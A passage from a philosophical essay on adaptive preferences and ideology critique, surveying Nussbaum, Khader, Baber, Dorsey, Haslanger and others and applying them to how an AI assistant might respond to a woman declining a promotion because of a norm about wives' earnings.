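- control over one's surroundings, through political participation, property and work

The list is mainly a guide to constitutional principles. When a society chooses those principles, Nussbaum would give weight to a habitual preference to have something on the list, but not to an equally habitual preference to go without it. Citizens don't have to use what the list guarantees. A government that follows it must make sure that a woman can compete for a senior job, but should not make her take it. On this view, the woman in the promotion case may already have what she is owed, since her employer has made the offer, but not if her husband would beat her for accepting.

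Nussbaum still gives people's desires a supporting role. The women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes and wouldn't have gone back. This is some evidence that the programme was good for them, although people often approve of whatever they have become used to. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from the standpoint of one time in her life and bad from the standpoint of another.

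A welfarist, who measures how well a life is going by the person's own attitudes, can try to do without the list. *Adaptive preferences* (2012) defends the idea that the basic minimum owed to everyone is success in some project they value. This standard gives nobody a reason to push people into lives they don't value. But it brings back Sen's problem, because poverty can affect which projects a person values.

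### Khader's definition, condition by condition

Serene Khader agrees with Nussbaum that harm is what makes an adaptive preference a problem. In a 2011 book on women's empowerment, she defines adaptive preferences by three conditions, all of which must hold.

The preference must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing. Khader deliberately keeps this notion vague and minimal, because people from different cultures are more likely to agree on the basics than on a full picture of a good life. A mother's preference for always eating last and least would probably meet this condition if it left her underweight, while a man's preference for staying in a dull job with decent pay would not.

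The person must also have formed the preference under conditions that don't support basic flourishing. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains, Khader avoids saying that these conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

Finally, we must have reason to think that the preference depends on those conditions. Khader words this in two ways. The first is that people might be persuaded to change the preference if they examined it and experienced better conditions. The second is that they would not have formed it under better conditions in the first place. One can be true without the other. A woman of sixty who never learned to read might well have wanted to learn if her village had had a school, but it doesn't follow that she would enrol in a class now.

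Khader's example of the bullfighter helps to explain why harm alone doesn't make a preference adaptive. A bullfighter may lose his life in the ring, so his preference is hard to reconcile with basic flourishing. But if he had good alternatives when he took it up, and would go on fighting however many more we gave him, the preference isn't adaptive, though we may still think he is foolish. If he entered the ring because it was the only way out of poverty, and would leave it for a steady job, his preference is much more plausibly adaptive.

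Khader combines the definition with a method she calls deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it relies on a view of what is good for people, and deliberative because those who want to help must talk with the people concerned to work out what that view means locally. Suppose an aid worker suspects that women in a village eat too little because of a custom. She would first ask them how the custom affects their lives, and if they agreed that it harmed them, she and the women would look for a remedy together.

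Khader has practical reasons for this, based on mistakes that outsiders tend to make. They may think someone chose what she wants most when she only chose the best option available. They may miss that she is giving up one part of her welfare to protect another. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because angering her husband would lose her his income and her physical safety. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

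The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the woman at risk of HIV is an odd case for a theory of preferences. She is choosing the less immediate of two dangers, and nothing seems wrong with what she prefers. Khader grants that people with adaptive preferences can choose rationally, and says that when they do, outsiders should change only the conditions. The reviewer wonders why we should call such preferences adaptive at all, rather than just say that someone made a choice under bad conditions.

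Deliberation also helps answer the charge of paternalism, as long as the people concerned want to flourish. Khader thinks most of them do. She criticises Nussbaum and Sen for suggesting that oppressed people generally don't want what is good for them, when usually there is only some of it they don't want. A woman who eats last may fight for her daughter's schooling, and an aid worker can build on that. Khader admits that a person who really doesn't want to flourish remains a difficult case for her theory.

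### Are they just making the best of it?

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, the philosopher H. E. Baber (2017) argues that adaptive preferences are rare and that the women Nussbaum describes didn't have them. Baber thinks they had taken the best deal they thought they could get. Vasanti most wanted a home without beatings, then a home with occasional beatings, then no home at all. She thought her first choice was out of reach. When it turned out that her family would take her back, contrary to custom, she left her husband, though her preferences hadn't changed.

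Baber reads Jayamma the same way. On this reading, Jayamma would gladly have taken a better job, but nobody like her ever got one, so she avoided getting angry about it. Baber compares this to her own dieting. She has stopped craving bread and cheese, but she would eat them every day if she could without gaining weight.

The argument depends on what we mean by a preference. Baber defines it as a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information, whether or not the person feels any desire for it. She suggests that someone who has never heard of Sanskrit might prefer studying it to Spanish. In this sense, the women in Andhra Pradesh preferred clean water all along, and the programme only told them they could get it. A government could then satisfy people's preferences without approving of their deprivation, and would not need Nussbaum's list to justify building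 a well.

Baber is probably right about Vasanti, who never thought the beatings were acceptable and left when she could. The evidence about the other women is thinner. Baber complains that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what she believed her rights were, but Baber didn't either. If a preference is defined as what a person would choose with full information, learning something new can never change it. That definition makes it too easy to conclude that the women in Andhra Pradesh wanted the same things before and after the programme.

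Norms are a harder case for Baber than poverty, because some people endorse the rule that holds them back. She answers that they may not know of any other rule, or may be describing the local code when a researcher asks for their opinion. She cites surveys in which the share of women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44% to 21% in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39% to 10% in Benin over a similar period. Baber attributes such changes to education and to knowledge of how other people live. But the figures would look the same if many women had really held the view and then changed their values. Baber accepts that some women might prefer to live under such a code even if they had all the relevant information.

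There is little good evidence on how common adaptation is. LibreTexts describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that has followed people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, earlier deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to do so. This might be adaptation, but Baber could reply that teenagers from poor families needed a wage more. David Clark reviewed the evidence from development studies and found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt.

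Baber and Khader disagree less than they seem to. Khader also warns outsiders against mistaking a forced bargain for a deep preference. They disagree more about what to do. Baber finds awareness programmes insulting, and would give poor women money, roads, electricity and decent policing instead. But money wouldn't help a woman who didn't know her village could ask for a health visitor. On Baber's own account, the women in Andhra Pradesh needed information, and a programme gave it to them.

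### Who is the authority on a person's good?

Another objection to Nussbaum is that her approach can disrespect people without forcing them to do anything. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. It shows primary recognition respect when it lets them live by their own convictions, and Nussbaum's list allows this because people can ignore the opportunities it guarantees. It shows secondary recognition respect when it treats them as authorities on their own good. According to Terlazzo, a state fails to do this if it officially declares what makes a life fully human, because it tells anyone who disagrees that they have misunderstood their own life.

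Terlazzo illustrates the difference with two American founding documents. The Constitution gives each state two senators, and a citizen can go along with this while thinking it a bad rule. The Declaration of Independence calls it self-evident that all men are created equal, which implies that anyone who disagrees is mistaken about morality.

Since the late 1990s, Nussbaum has presented her list of capabilities as a political agreement that people with very different religions and philosophies could all accept. Terlazzo argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because of how Nussbaum defines a capability. A girl is fully able to read only if she has learned how and can get books. Other items on the list seem to require that a person also see value in them. A man brought up to think only of himself is not really able to care about others, even if he has many neighbours. So if a woman sees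 no value in an item, Nussbaum may have to say that the woman lacks that capability and that her refusal isn't yet a free choice.

Requiring an adaptive preference to come from deprivation has the worst consequences for people who have already suffered injustice. Suppose two women both believe that girls should not go to school, but one grew up without a school and the other went to a good one. Under this requirement, only the first woman's preference is adaptive. She could travel, study and think about it for twenty years, and it would still count as adaptive until she changed her mind. The second woman would be treated as an authority on her own good, even though she holds the same opinion.

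This is a serious problem for the account that Terlazzo attributes to Nussbaum, who never gave a full definition herself. The more general complaint about respect is weaker, because a state that punishes men for beating their wives can hardly stay neutral on whether a wife deserves it. Terlazzo also allows that a state's other obligations may sometimes outweigh secondary recognition respect. She suggests calling a preference adaptive if the person herself would be very unlikely to want it after careful reflection in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's could help identify the obstacles she might face, without implying that she is wrong if she still disagrees.

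Elizabeth Barnes raises a similar worry about disability. Many disabled people say they are content as they are, and others are quick to explain this as adaptation. Suppose a deaf woman says she doesn't want to hear. If we discount this because hearing is part of a good life, we assume what she denies. She also loses her say in the matter. If a society draws up its list of capabilities by agreement but leaves out everyone whose preferences seem adapted, it will hear only from people who already accept the list. Some philosophers regard such unjustified mistrust as an injustice in itself, even if nobody interferes in the person's life.

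Khader's definition handles the deaf woman better than a simple test of harm, as long as better conditions mean good schools, interpreters and friends who sign. If she has all of these and still doesn't wish to hear, her preference isn't adaptive. But the definition also allows someone to count hearing among the better conditions and reach the opposite verdict. Sen's widows are an easier case, because a doctor could examine a widow who says she is well and find that she is anaemic, whereas no examination could show that the deaf woman is wrong about whether deafness is bad for her.

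### Bringing autonomy back in

Khader's definition leaves out autonomy, and Terlazzo's suggestion leaves out any judgment of what is good for people. On a mixed theory that includes both, a preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person lacked the alternatives she needed to make it her own. The theory has two versions, which differ on what counts as an alternative.

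A man with severe depression may not want treatment. In one version of the mixed theory, his preference becomes his own only if he could seriously consider an alternative that was worth having. In the other, he only needs to have had an alternative that he thought worth considering, even if everyone else thinks it worthless. Requiring valuable alternatives makes it easier to identify people who need help, but again lets someone else decide what is valuable. Accepting the man's own view of his alternatives shows him more respect, but will miss some people who need help. The argument for the mixed theory concludes that respecting the person's agency matters more than being effective at identifying those people. That is a reasonable choice for a government, although a friend who could keep bringing up treatment might choose differently.

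*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) criticizes the word "preference" and replaces it with "belief", "choice", "desire" and "value". The woman who wants to turn down the promotion could be in any of these states. She may believe, wrongly, that marriages fail when the wife earns more. She may be choosing peace at home over money. She may have no desire for a senior job because she has never pictured herself in one. Or one of her values may be that a husband should provide for his family.

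These differences affect what an adviser can usefully do. Evidence can correct the belief, a conversation with her husband might change the choice, and meeting a few women who enjoy senior jobs might awaken the desire. The value is the hardest to change, and trying to change it risks the most harm, because people's values are central to their sense of who they are. The article warns that trying to change a person's values can cause inner conflict and distress, and can leave her less able to act. It also says that some communities hold certain values sacred, so that merely weighing them against other things violates them. This is a problem for Khader, whose method is deliberation. If a woman regards her marriage vows as sacred, even a polite question about what they are worth to her in salary may offend her.

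### Khader's conditions and the promotion

Declining the promotion doesn't clearly conflict with the woman's basic flourishing. If she already earns a comfortable salary, she can turn down a raise and still be healthy, safe and respected. To judge this, the assistant would need to know what she earns now, whether she can spend it as she likes, and whether she could support herself if the marriage ended. Her request contains none of this. It shows that her husband earns less than the new job pays, but not whether the couple can live on their current income.

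It also matters whether the preference applies only to this job or to every job she will ever have. Turning down one promotion may do her little harm. A rule that she must never earn more than her husband could harm her much more, because it caps her income at his. If he lost his job, she would have to stop working too. She may not have thought about this, and an assistant could fairly ask her what she would do then.

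The condition about how the preference was formed depends on her past. The assistant would have to know whether she went to school as long as her brothers did, whether she had money of her own, and what happened to women in her family who disobeyed their husbands. Her country is a poor substitute for these facts, because the assistant can't tell from national figures, such as those from Ipsos, how a particular woman grew up.

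Even a full biography might not settle whether the woman's preference formed under bad conditions. Suppose she comes from a prosperous family, went to a good university and learned the norm at home. If only poverty, violence and lack of schooling count as bad conditions, her preference isn't adaptive on Khader's definition, however sexist the norm may be. If growing up with the norm is itself a bad condition, then every woman who learned it from her family meets the condition, and it can't be used to distinguish between them. To choose between these readings, we would need to know whether the norm is unjust, and Khader's idea of flourishing is too vague to settle that.

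Whether the woman would drop the preference under better conditions is the easiest of the three to ask about. The assistant could ask whether she would take the job if her husband were delighted about it. Only the woman who fears a quarrel would say yes, and Baber would add that she has wanted the job all along and that only the consequences of taking it need to change. The believer would say no, but she would be predicting her reaction to a life she has never lived, and Khader's condition concerns what people come to think after they have experienced better conditions. An assistant can describe couples in which the wife earns more, but it can't give her the experience of living that way.

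Khader wrote her definition for people who can spend months with a community and help change its circumstances. An assistant that has read one message can't establish that the woman's preference meets all three conditions, so it has no basis for treating the preference as adaptive. It can still use the definition to decide what to ask. The most useful question is probably whether she could manage on her own salary if she had to, since she can answer it immediately, and the answer matters whether she believes in the norm or only fears a quarrel.

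## Does it matter that a preference is an adaptation?

Suppose the Deferential Wife came to want to defer because she had few other options. Dale Dorsey thinks it would be a mistake to discount her preference for that reason. His *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) takes no stand on whether preferences like hers are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. He could agree that Jayamma deserved better pay at the brick kiln and still deny that her having adapted is any part of the reason.

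He criticizes what he calls the adaptive preference intuition, the idea that when a preference is adaptive, we have reason to believe something is wrong with it. "Adaptive" here has its broad sense, which doesn't require the adjustment to be unconscious or harmful.

### Dorsey's two tests

Dorsey sets two tests for any explanation of what is wrong with adaptive preferences. The explanation must identify something that would make these preferences problematic (the explanatory test), and it must give adaptation some part in the problem (the red herring test).

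His analogy is with Chevrolets, and we can fill in the details. Someone's Chevrolet has worn brakes, and a neighbour says the car is dangerous because it is a Chevrolet. The worn brakes explain the danger. The make is irrelevant to it, since a Toyota with the same brakes would be just as dangerous and a Chevrolet with new ones would be fine.

One candidate explanation is that what the person prefers is objectively bad for them. Suppose a miner has come to prefer working without a mask because his employer never supplied one. The dust is bad for his lungs whatever he prefers, so the explanation passes the explanatory test, at least for anyone who accepts that some things are bad for people regardless of what they want. But a hobbyist who has masks and sands old paint without one damages his lungs in the same way. The explanation applies equally to him, though he hasn't adapted to anything,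 so it fails the red herring test.

Lack of autonomy isn't unique to adaptive preferences either. Colburn says the problem is covert influence, but a cinema audience that wants ice cream because of subliminal images is also covertly influenced, and nobody has taken away any of its options. Colburn could reply that he defines adaptation as an unconscious process, so every adaptive preference involves covert influence. Adaptation would then be a reliable sign of the problem, but the problem would still be the covert influence.

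Another candidate is a bias towards the likely, which a person has if she cares more about an option merely because she is more likely to get it, much as an impatient person cares more about a pleasure merely because it is sooner. This is different from sensible planning, in which she applies for the jobs she might get but doesn't change her mind about which job is best. The explanation does well on the red herring test because the bias is so close to adaptation itself. But it has trouble with the explanatory test. A student with a weak voice who loses interest in singing opera and becomes absorbed in stage lighting may have this bias, yet nothing is obviously wrong with her love of lighting.

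Another view is that adaptation is bad in itself. This view passes the red herring test trivially, but people adapt all the time without apparent harm. Someone who moves from Naples to Oslo may stop missing the beach and start looking forward to snow. A defender could call this change a small defect that other things outweigh, but would then have to say what the defect is.

The remaining definition is Khader's, which combines harm with bad conditions. Two women might each refuse to see a doctor about a lump in the breast. One grew up in a village without a clinic and doesn't trust doctors. The other is a banker in Zurich who has been reading a misleading website. Only the villager's preference can be adaptive on Khader's definition, yet the tumour is equally dangerous to both. If the danger to her health explains what is wrong with the villager's refusal, the explanation again doesn't depend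 on her preference being an adaptation.

Khader has a good reply. She wants to know how to help as well as what is wrong, and a nearby clinic might change the villager's mind but would do nothing for the banker. Dorsey can accept this, because the history of a preference can help us choose a remedy without being part of the harm.

Another reply is that adaptation might do harm only in combination with something else, as some medicines are dangerous only with alcohol. But then the villager's refusal should be worse for her than the banker's is for the banker, and it is hard to see how. Unlike the banker, the villager may have a complaint against a government that never built a clinic. But that complaint is about how others treated her, and she would have it even if she still wanted a doctor.

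### Is adaptation a mistake in reasoning?

Eftekhari's *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) answers Dorsey by arguing that some adaptive preferences involve a particular error. It uses the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between judging options on one criterion at a time and judging them all things considered. Suppose a woman is choosing between a car that uses less fuel and one with a more elegant interior. She cares more about fuel because she has a long commute. If the efficient car becomes unavailable, she has a good reason to buy the other one, but no reason to decide that fuel matters less than she thought, since her commute is still just as long.

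The same goes for the fox. Being unable to reach the grapes gives him a reason to look for food elsewhere, but it has no bearing on whether they are sweet. If he concludes that they are sour because he can't reach them, he has changed his mind for the wrong sort of reason.

This explanation does better on Dorsey's tests than the others. It doesn't apply to harmless adaptation, since a buyer who says "I'd rather have had the other one, but this will do" makes no error. The error is also a response to an option being unavailable, which is what adaptation is. Dorsey could still answer that the underlying fault is drawing a conclusion from an irrelevant fact. A buyer who stops caring about fuel because the salesman was charming commits the same fault. The explanation also leaves open how much the error matters, because the fox loses nothing by it while the grapes are out of reach.

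It also doesn't apply to the believer in the promotion case, whose job offer is still open. It might apply to a user whose assistant remembers earlier conversations. Suppose she said in March that she wanted a promotion because her roof leaked and she couldn't afford to fix it. In April her husband objects, and she says that money has never mattered much to her. The assistant could fairly ask about the roof, since it would only need a record of the reason she gave before and not an opinion on what wives should earn.

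### When adapting is good for a person

In 2009, the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He holds that our ordinary preferences give us reasons to act, though other reasons can outweigh them, and he presumes that adaptive ones do too. He tells the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal. Suppose a man fails to get into medical school and comes to want to be a nurse. If he thinks it over and is glad to want this, he has as much reason to pursue nursing as anyone else who wants to be a nurse.

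Bruckner uses "adaptive" narrowly. He excludes changes in preference that rest on a false belief about an option, so the fox in the usual version of the story doesn't count. He also excludes much of what the philosopher Ann Levey counts as adaptive. Her examples include her love of meatloaf, which her mother cooked very well, and her dislike of high heels and make-up, which began when her brothers made fun of her first attempts to wear them.

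The choice of definition matters for the promotion case. The believer learned a rule from her mother and may never have adjusted her wants to what she could get, so her preference might not be adaptive on a narrow definition. It is adaptive on Levey's definition, but so is nearly every other preference, so an assistant would learn very little from the label.

An opponent might say that someone who aims extremely low to avoid disappointment is wasting her life, however pleased she is with her aims. Bruckner resists this because it makes what is worth wanting depend on a person's talents. But his reliance on her own appraisal has the same weakness that the example of Benson's student exposed in other theories of endorsement. Bruckner concedes that he needs a better account of reflection, since a person might reflect and still endorse preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea.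 But requiring full information about every alternative would ask too much of anyone.

Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone at one time and bad at another. The argument rests on transformative experiences, which change people so deeply that they come to care about different things. For example, a girl of eighteen could train as a vet or marry young, as her family expects. Either would change her in this way. She marries, and at forty her life revolves around her children, her church and her garden. According to Terlazzo, this life may now be better for her than a vet's life would be, because of the person she has become. It may also be true that at eighteen she would have done better to become the person that training as a vet would have made her. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely defended theories of well-being.

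This supports Dorsey. The two judgments concern the same preference with the same history but reach different verdicts, so the history alone can't settle the verdict. The difference also matters when giving advice. Telling the woman of forty that she should retrain because her contentment is adaptive could harm her, and the opposite mistake would be to treat her contentment as a reason for marrying off her daughter at eighteen.

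The woman with the promotion is in both positions, because her upbringing has already changed her and ten years of running a department might change her again. How she feels about the job today is good evidence of whether she would enjoy the first months, but weaker evidence of whether she would enjoy the tenth year.

### Adaptation as a warning sign

The best reply to Dorsey is that adaptation could be a sign of harm even if it doesn't cause any. Doctors take a persistent cough seriously because it can be a sign of illness, although the cough itself is rarely dangerous. The intuition Dorsey attacks is only that adaptation gives us reason to believe something is wrong, and a symptom can give us that reason.

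Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 in 100 ordinary preferences go against the holder's interests, compared with 40 in 100 preferences that people formed when most options were closed to them. An adviser who learns that a preference is of the second kind should be four times as worried about it, but 60 in 100 of these preferences still don't go against the holder's interests. If she overrides all 100, she corrects 40 people and wrongs 60. She would do more good than harm only if, on average, each correction did over one and a half times as much good as each wrongful override did harm.

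Asking has a much smaller downside. Suppose a question takes a minute, and half of the people whose preference goes against their interests reconsider when asked. Asking 100 people from the closed-options group would then help 20 of them, which is five minutes of asking per person helped. Asking 100 people about ordinary preferences would help 5, or twenty minutes per person helped. Five minutes is worth spending to help someone with a choice of career, but not with a choice of lunch.

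A question can also offend, usually because it singles people out. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (Marsh 2019) examines the habit of doubting disabled people who say they are happy. Elizabeth Barnes objects that an appeal to adaptation could equally explain away the happiness of gay people, or of women. Marsh isn't convinced, because a sceptic can use the argument only where she already thinks the condition is bad. That may make the sceptic consistent, but it supports Dorsey, because the sceptic's doubt then rests mostly on her belief that the condition is bad.

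Marsh has a better objection, which is that everyone adapts. People live longer and are richer and better educated than a century ago, but they aren't clearly much happier. Most of us also overlook much of what is wrong with our lives. Someone who doubts a disabled person's contentment on these grounds should doubt her own as well. By the same reasoning, an assistant that questions the woman who declines a promotion should also question a man who accepts one with a seventy-hour week because everyone in his office works that way.

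Marsh also argues from moral risk. If the doubters are wrong, they have caused pain and shown disrespect, and they should take that risk seriously if they can't be confident that they are right. In the invented example, the pain and disrespect add to the harm done to each of the 60.

Adaptation doesn't make everyone in a bad situation say they are content. Marsh quotes a woman with brittle bones who hates her condition, and cites a survey in which 58% of patients with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. Because their answers vary, we learn something when a person in a hard situation says they are content.

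A person's testimony about their own life is better evidence on some questions than on others. Marsh imagines a deaf woman, Anita, who is in a good position to know whether she is happy and whether she values being deaf. If she has never heard, she is in a weaker position to know whether she would have been happier with hearing. A hearing person who is sure that deafness would have made him miserable has the same problem. The believer's prediction about life as the higher earner is weak evidence for the same reason.

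### What Dorsey could answer

Dorsey could accept that adaptation is a warning sign and deny that this affects his argument. If one factory's Chevrolets tended to have bad brakes, the make would be a reason to check the brakes, but once a mechanic had checked them, the owner would learn nothing more from the make. Similarly, if we find that the woman with the promotion has savings, a good idea of what the job involves, and a husband who would welcome either decision, her upbringing adds little to what we know about her interests.

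The comparison is less helpful when nobody can make the check. People don't agree on what a good life is the way mechanics agree on what good brakes are. Benson's student would answer every question about her interests using the values that are in doubt. Her history is still relevant, but it is weak evidence and so a poor basis for overruling her.

Dorsey could also ask whether adaptation is the warning sign at all. The invented figure of 40 in 100 was for people who had few options, some of whom will have adapted while others went on wanting what they couldn't get. A miner who hates working without a mask breathes the same dust as one who has come to prefer it. If the rate of harm is the same in both groups, the lack of options is the warning sign, and adaptation is a red herring here too. Adaptation might even go with less harm, because people who accept what they can't change are spared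 some frustration. To find out, a researcher would have to compare people who adapted with people who didn't but had equally few options, using a standard of their interests that didn't already count adaptation as harm.

Jessica Begon points out that a preference can be called adaptive because it is a bad guide either to what is best for the person or to what others owe her. Suppose a wheelchair user says she doesn't mind that the town library has no ramp. She may be right about her own interests, since she does all her reading on a tablet. The town would still be wrong to conclude that it needn't build a ramp. We can reject that conclusion without suggesting that she is irrational.

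The same distinction applies to the promotion. The woman may be right to decline it, and the assistant can help her do so. But her decision doesn't entitle her employer to stop offering senior jobs to women.

### What an assistant can do with a hint

An assistant seldom learns that a user formed a preference when she had few options. At most it gets a hint, such as a remark about what wives should earn. To see how informative the hint is, we can extend the invented example to 1,000 women who ask for help declining a promotion. Suppose 200 of them formed the preference when they had few options, and 60% of those women mention the norm, compared with 30% of the other 800. Suppose also that within each group, the women who mention the norm are no more likely than the others to be acting against their interests.

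| Invented numbers | Few options | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who ask | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Declining goes against their interests | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Mention the norm | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Mention the norm, and declining goes against their interests | 48 | 24 | 72 |

Before reading any remark about wives, the assistant should put the chance that declining is a mistake at 160 in 1,000, or 16%. After reading one, it should put the chance at 72 in 360, or 20%. The increase is small because most of the women who mention the norm had other options when they formed the preference. Stronger evidence that a woman had few options would raise the chance further, but never above 40%, the rate among women who certainly had few options.

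If a question is worth asking when the chance of a mistake is 20%, it is probably worth asking when the chance is 16%. So the assistant has little reason to ask only women who mention their husbands' pay. It could ask anyone who is about to turn down a large raise, including a man who wants to keep his Fridays free. Asking more widely would catch more mistakes, and the believer would have less reason to feel singled out for her beliefs.

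## Judging the norm instead of the person who holds it

An assistant knows very little about the woman's upbringing, marriage or state of mind, but it does know the rule she cited, that a wife should not earn more than her husband. If that rule is unjust, critics can say so without knowing her or deciding whether she reasoned badly or had too few options. They still have to explain what makes a norm unjust, or the beliefs behind it ideological, rather than just report their own opinion of it.

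### From false consciousness to good subjects

*Ideology and False Consciousness* (McCarney, 2005) points out that Karl Marx never used the phrase "false consciousness", though many people credit him with it. His collaborator Friedrich Engels used it in an 1893 letter, *Engels to Franz Mehring*, ten years after Marx's death. In the letter, Engels describes ideology as thinking in which the thinker doesn't know his real motives and supposes that his ideas came only from earlier ideas. One example is the belief that free trade won because Adam Smith reasoned better than his predecessors, and not because the economy had changed. If that were so, Engels joked, Richard the Lionheart could have saved Europe five hundred years of misery by introducing free trade instead of going on crusade.

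Engels was writing about theorists. In 1923 the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács applied the idea to whole classes, arguing that daily life under capitalism distorts their beliefs. He compared what workers actually thought with what they would think if they fully understood their position and interests. The second resembles an informed preference, but for a class. The political risk is that a party that claims to know what workers would think can overrule the workers it speaks for.

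Louis Althusser, writing in France around 1970, was more interested in how people learn their roles than in mistaken beliefs. Haslanger (2020) explains in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* that he contrasted the police and the courts, which work mainly by force, with schools, churches and families, which get people to adopt norms as their own. A school teaches a child to read, but also how someone in her future job ought to behave. People who learn this well are "good subjects", who "work all by themselves". The believer in the promotion case may be one of them. Perhaps nobody has threatened her, and her husband may not know about the offer.

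This explains how a norm can last without force, but it doesn't show that the norm is bad, since people also follow harmless norms, such as queueing, without being forced to.

### Geuss's three grounds

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), Raymond Geuss distinguishes three grounds on which critics might call a set of beliefs ideological. The epistemic ground is that the beliefs are false or unwarranted, the functional ground is that they sustain domination, and the genetic ground is that people would drop them if they knew how they came to hold them.

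The epistemic ground covers more than factual errors. People may take a value judgment for a fact, one group's interest for everyone's, or a social arrangement for a natural one, as when they say that men are born providers. They may also fail to notice that a belief is making itself true. If managers expect women to quit and therefore give them dull work, more women will quit. Likewise, where people expect a marriage to suffer when the wife earns more, it might suffer because friends make jokes and the husband broods. For this reason Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, says that a successful ideology isn't always false. If an assistant looked up divorce figures for the woman's country and found that they supported her belief, it still wouldn't have learned whether the arrangement is fair.

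Falsehood is also too common to be the whole problem. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, observe that any shared picture of society simplifies it, so a critic who objects to every misleading picture will have to object to every shared picture. The critic's objection must also appeal to harm.

The functional ground does add this. Here Geuss separates beliefs that justify power from beliefs that merely keep it in place. People who think their rulers are ruthless and resistance is hopeless will obey without thinking the rulers are right. The woman who fears a quarrel obeys the norm in this way, while the believer thinks it is justified. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that the hardship and risk of resisting are often enough to explain obedience. Picket lines are cold and sometimes dangerous, and a worker who stays at home benefits anyway if the others win. Buchanan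 and Levinson reply that an ideology can stop people from considering resistance at all, so they never weigh the hardship and risk. Heath's explanation fits the woman who fears a quarrel, and their reply fits the believer.

The functional ground doesn't include an account of which power is wrong. Every society frustrates some wishes, for example through speed limits. Geuss considers narrowing the charge to power that one group holds over another, and then to power beyond what the society needs to keep going. In both cases, he finds, a critic would still have to show that the power is illegitimate. But a norm about wives' pay can harm wives whatever its origin, so the critic doesn't have to show that the norm exists because it serves the powerful, a claim Elster thinks is usually impossible to test.

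A familiar objection to the genetic ground is that the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. A pupil can learn the right date of a battle from a bad teacher. Geuss thinks a narrower version might survive, one that applies to people who hold a view only from motives they can't admit to themselves, and who would see no reason to keep it if they did. For example, a husband may say that he wants to spare his wife the stress of a senior job, but he might drop the argument if he admitted that he can't bear to come second. The believer seems to have no such hidden motive, since she knows that her mother taught her the norm and is grateful for it. The genetic ground also takes the critic back to what goes on in individual minds. The functional ground is more promising for judging a norm, if someone can supply the missing standard of injustice.

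### A norm can work without believers

Haslanger agrees with the philosopher Tommie Shelby that ideologies sustain injustice, but she denies that they consist of beliefs. Shelby defines an ideology as a widely held set of beliefs and implicit judgments that misrepresent society and thereby support unjust relations. Haslanger imagines a ruling elite that organizes a society around its doctrine while everyone else goes along for various other reasons. The ideology would operate even though few people believed in it. Where people do share the beliefs, we still need to explain where they got them.

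Haslanger's explanation is that people absorb a "cultural technē", a stock of public meanings, symbols and scripts that they use to coordinate with one another. For example, students who see a blackboard and a podium in a classroom know where the teacher will stand. An ideology is a cultural technē "gone wrong", either because it keeps people from recognizing what is valuable or because it organizes them unjustly. In *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values*, Haslanger (2023) compares an ideology to a language. It would be odd to call a language false, but people whose language was good only for insults and warnings would find it hard to learn anything together.

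Suppose the woman in the promotion case takes the job, and at a party a colleague asks her husband whether he does the ironing now. Everyone laughs, though perhaps nobody in the room thinks a wife should earn less than her husband. They get the joke because they all know the norm. Buchanan and Levinson answer that such shared meanings may still depend on beliefs, so changing what people believe could change the meanings too. That is probably true of the joke, which wouldn't be funny if nobody thought that anyone took the norm seriously.

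Haslanger thinks a critic can recognize that a technē has gone wrong without a complete theory of justice, just as we can know that slavery is wrong without one. The critic doesn't need an ideal for comparison either, since there are many acceptable ways to organize meals, for instance. One way to arrive at a justified complaint is consciousness raising, in which people who share a social position compare their experiences. It begins with someone's discomfort, which by itself may not justify a complaint, as when a child whines about bedtime. She then finds out from the others whether she is overreacting, has met one unpleasant person, or is being treated the way people in her position generally are. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in 1974, discovered that other people had considered all of them "ugly" because they were "smart". Each of them could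 have taken this for a private failing, but together they saw that it was a pattern and coined the term "smart-ugly" for it.

Haslanger says that at the end of this process, the group can have a claim that others must take seriously, though other claims may outweigh it. But discovering a pattern doesn't prove an injustice. Landlords could meet, compare their experiences of rent control and find that they all resent it. To tell whether a group's complaint is justified, we have to compare the group's burdens with those other people would bear if things changed.

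### Who could reasonably reject it?

Contractualists have a method for making this comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it goes against any principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement. Because the agreement is imaginary, the test is whether the people who bear a norm's costs could reasonably reject it, not whether they do.

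To test a norm this way, we consider each position a person could occupy under it and find the strongest objection someone in that position would have. The objection must appeal to something that anyone has reason to care about, such as health, education or freedom of choice, so mere distaste doesn't count. We then do the same for the alternatives. If someone's objection to the norm is stronger than anyone's objection to some alternative, that person can reasonably reject the norm. Scanlon doesn't let people add their objections together, so a thousand mild inconveniences can't outweigh one serious injury.

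*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) recommends Scanlon's approach for chatbots and social robots because it gives a structured way to model how people justify themselves to one another. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) says the approach is appealing because it avoids domination, where one party imposes its view on the rest.

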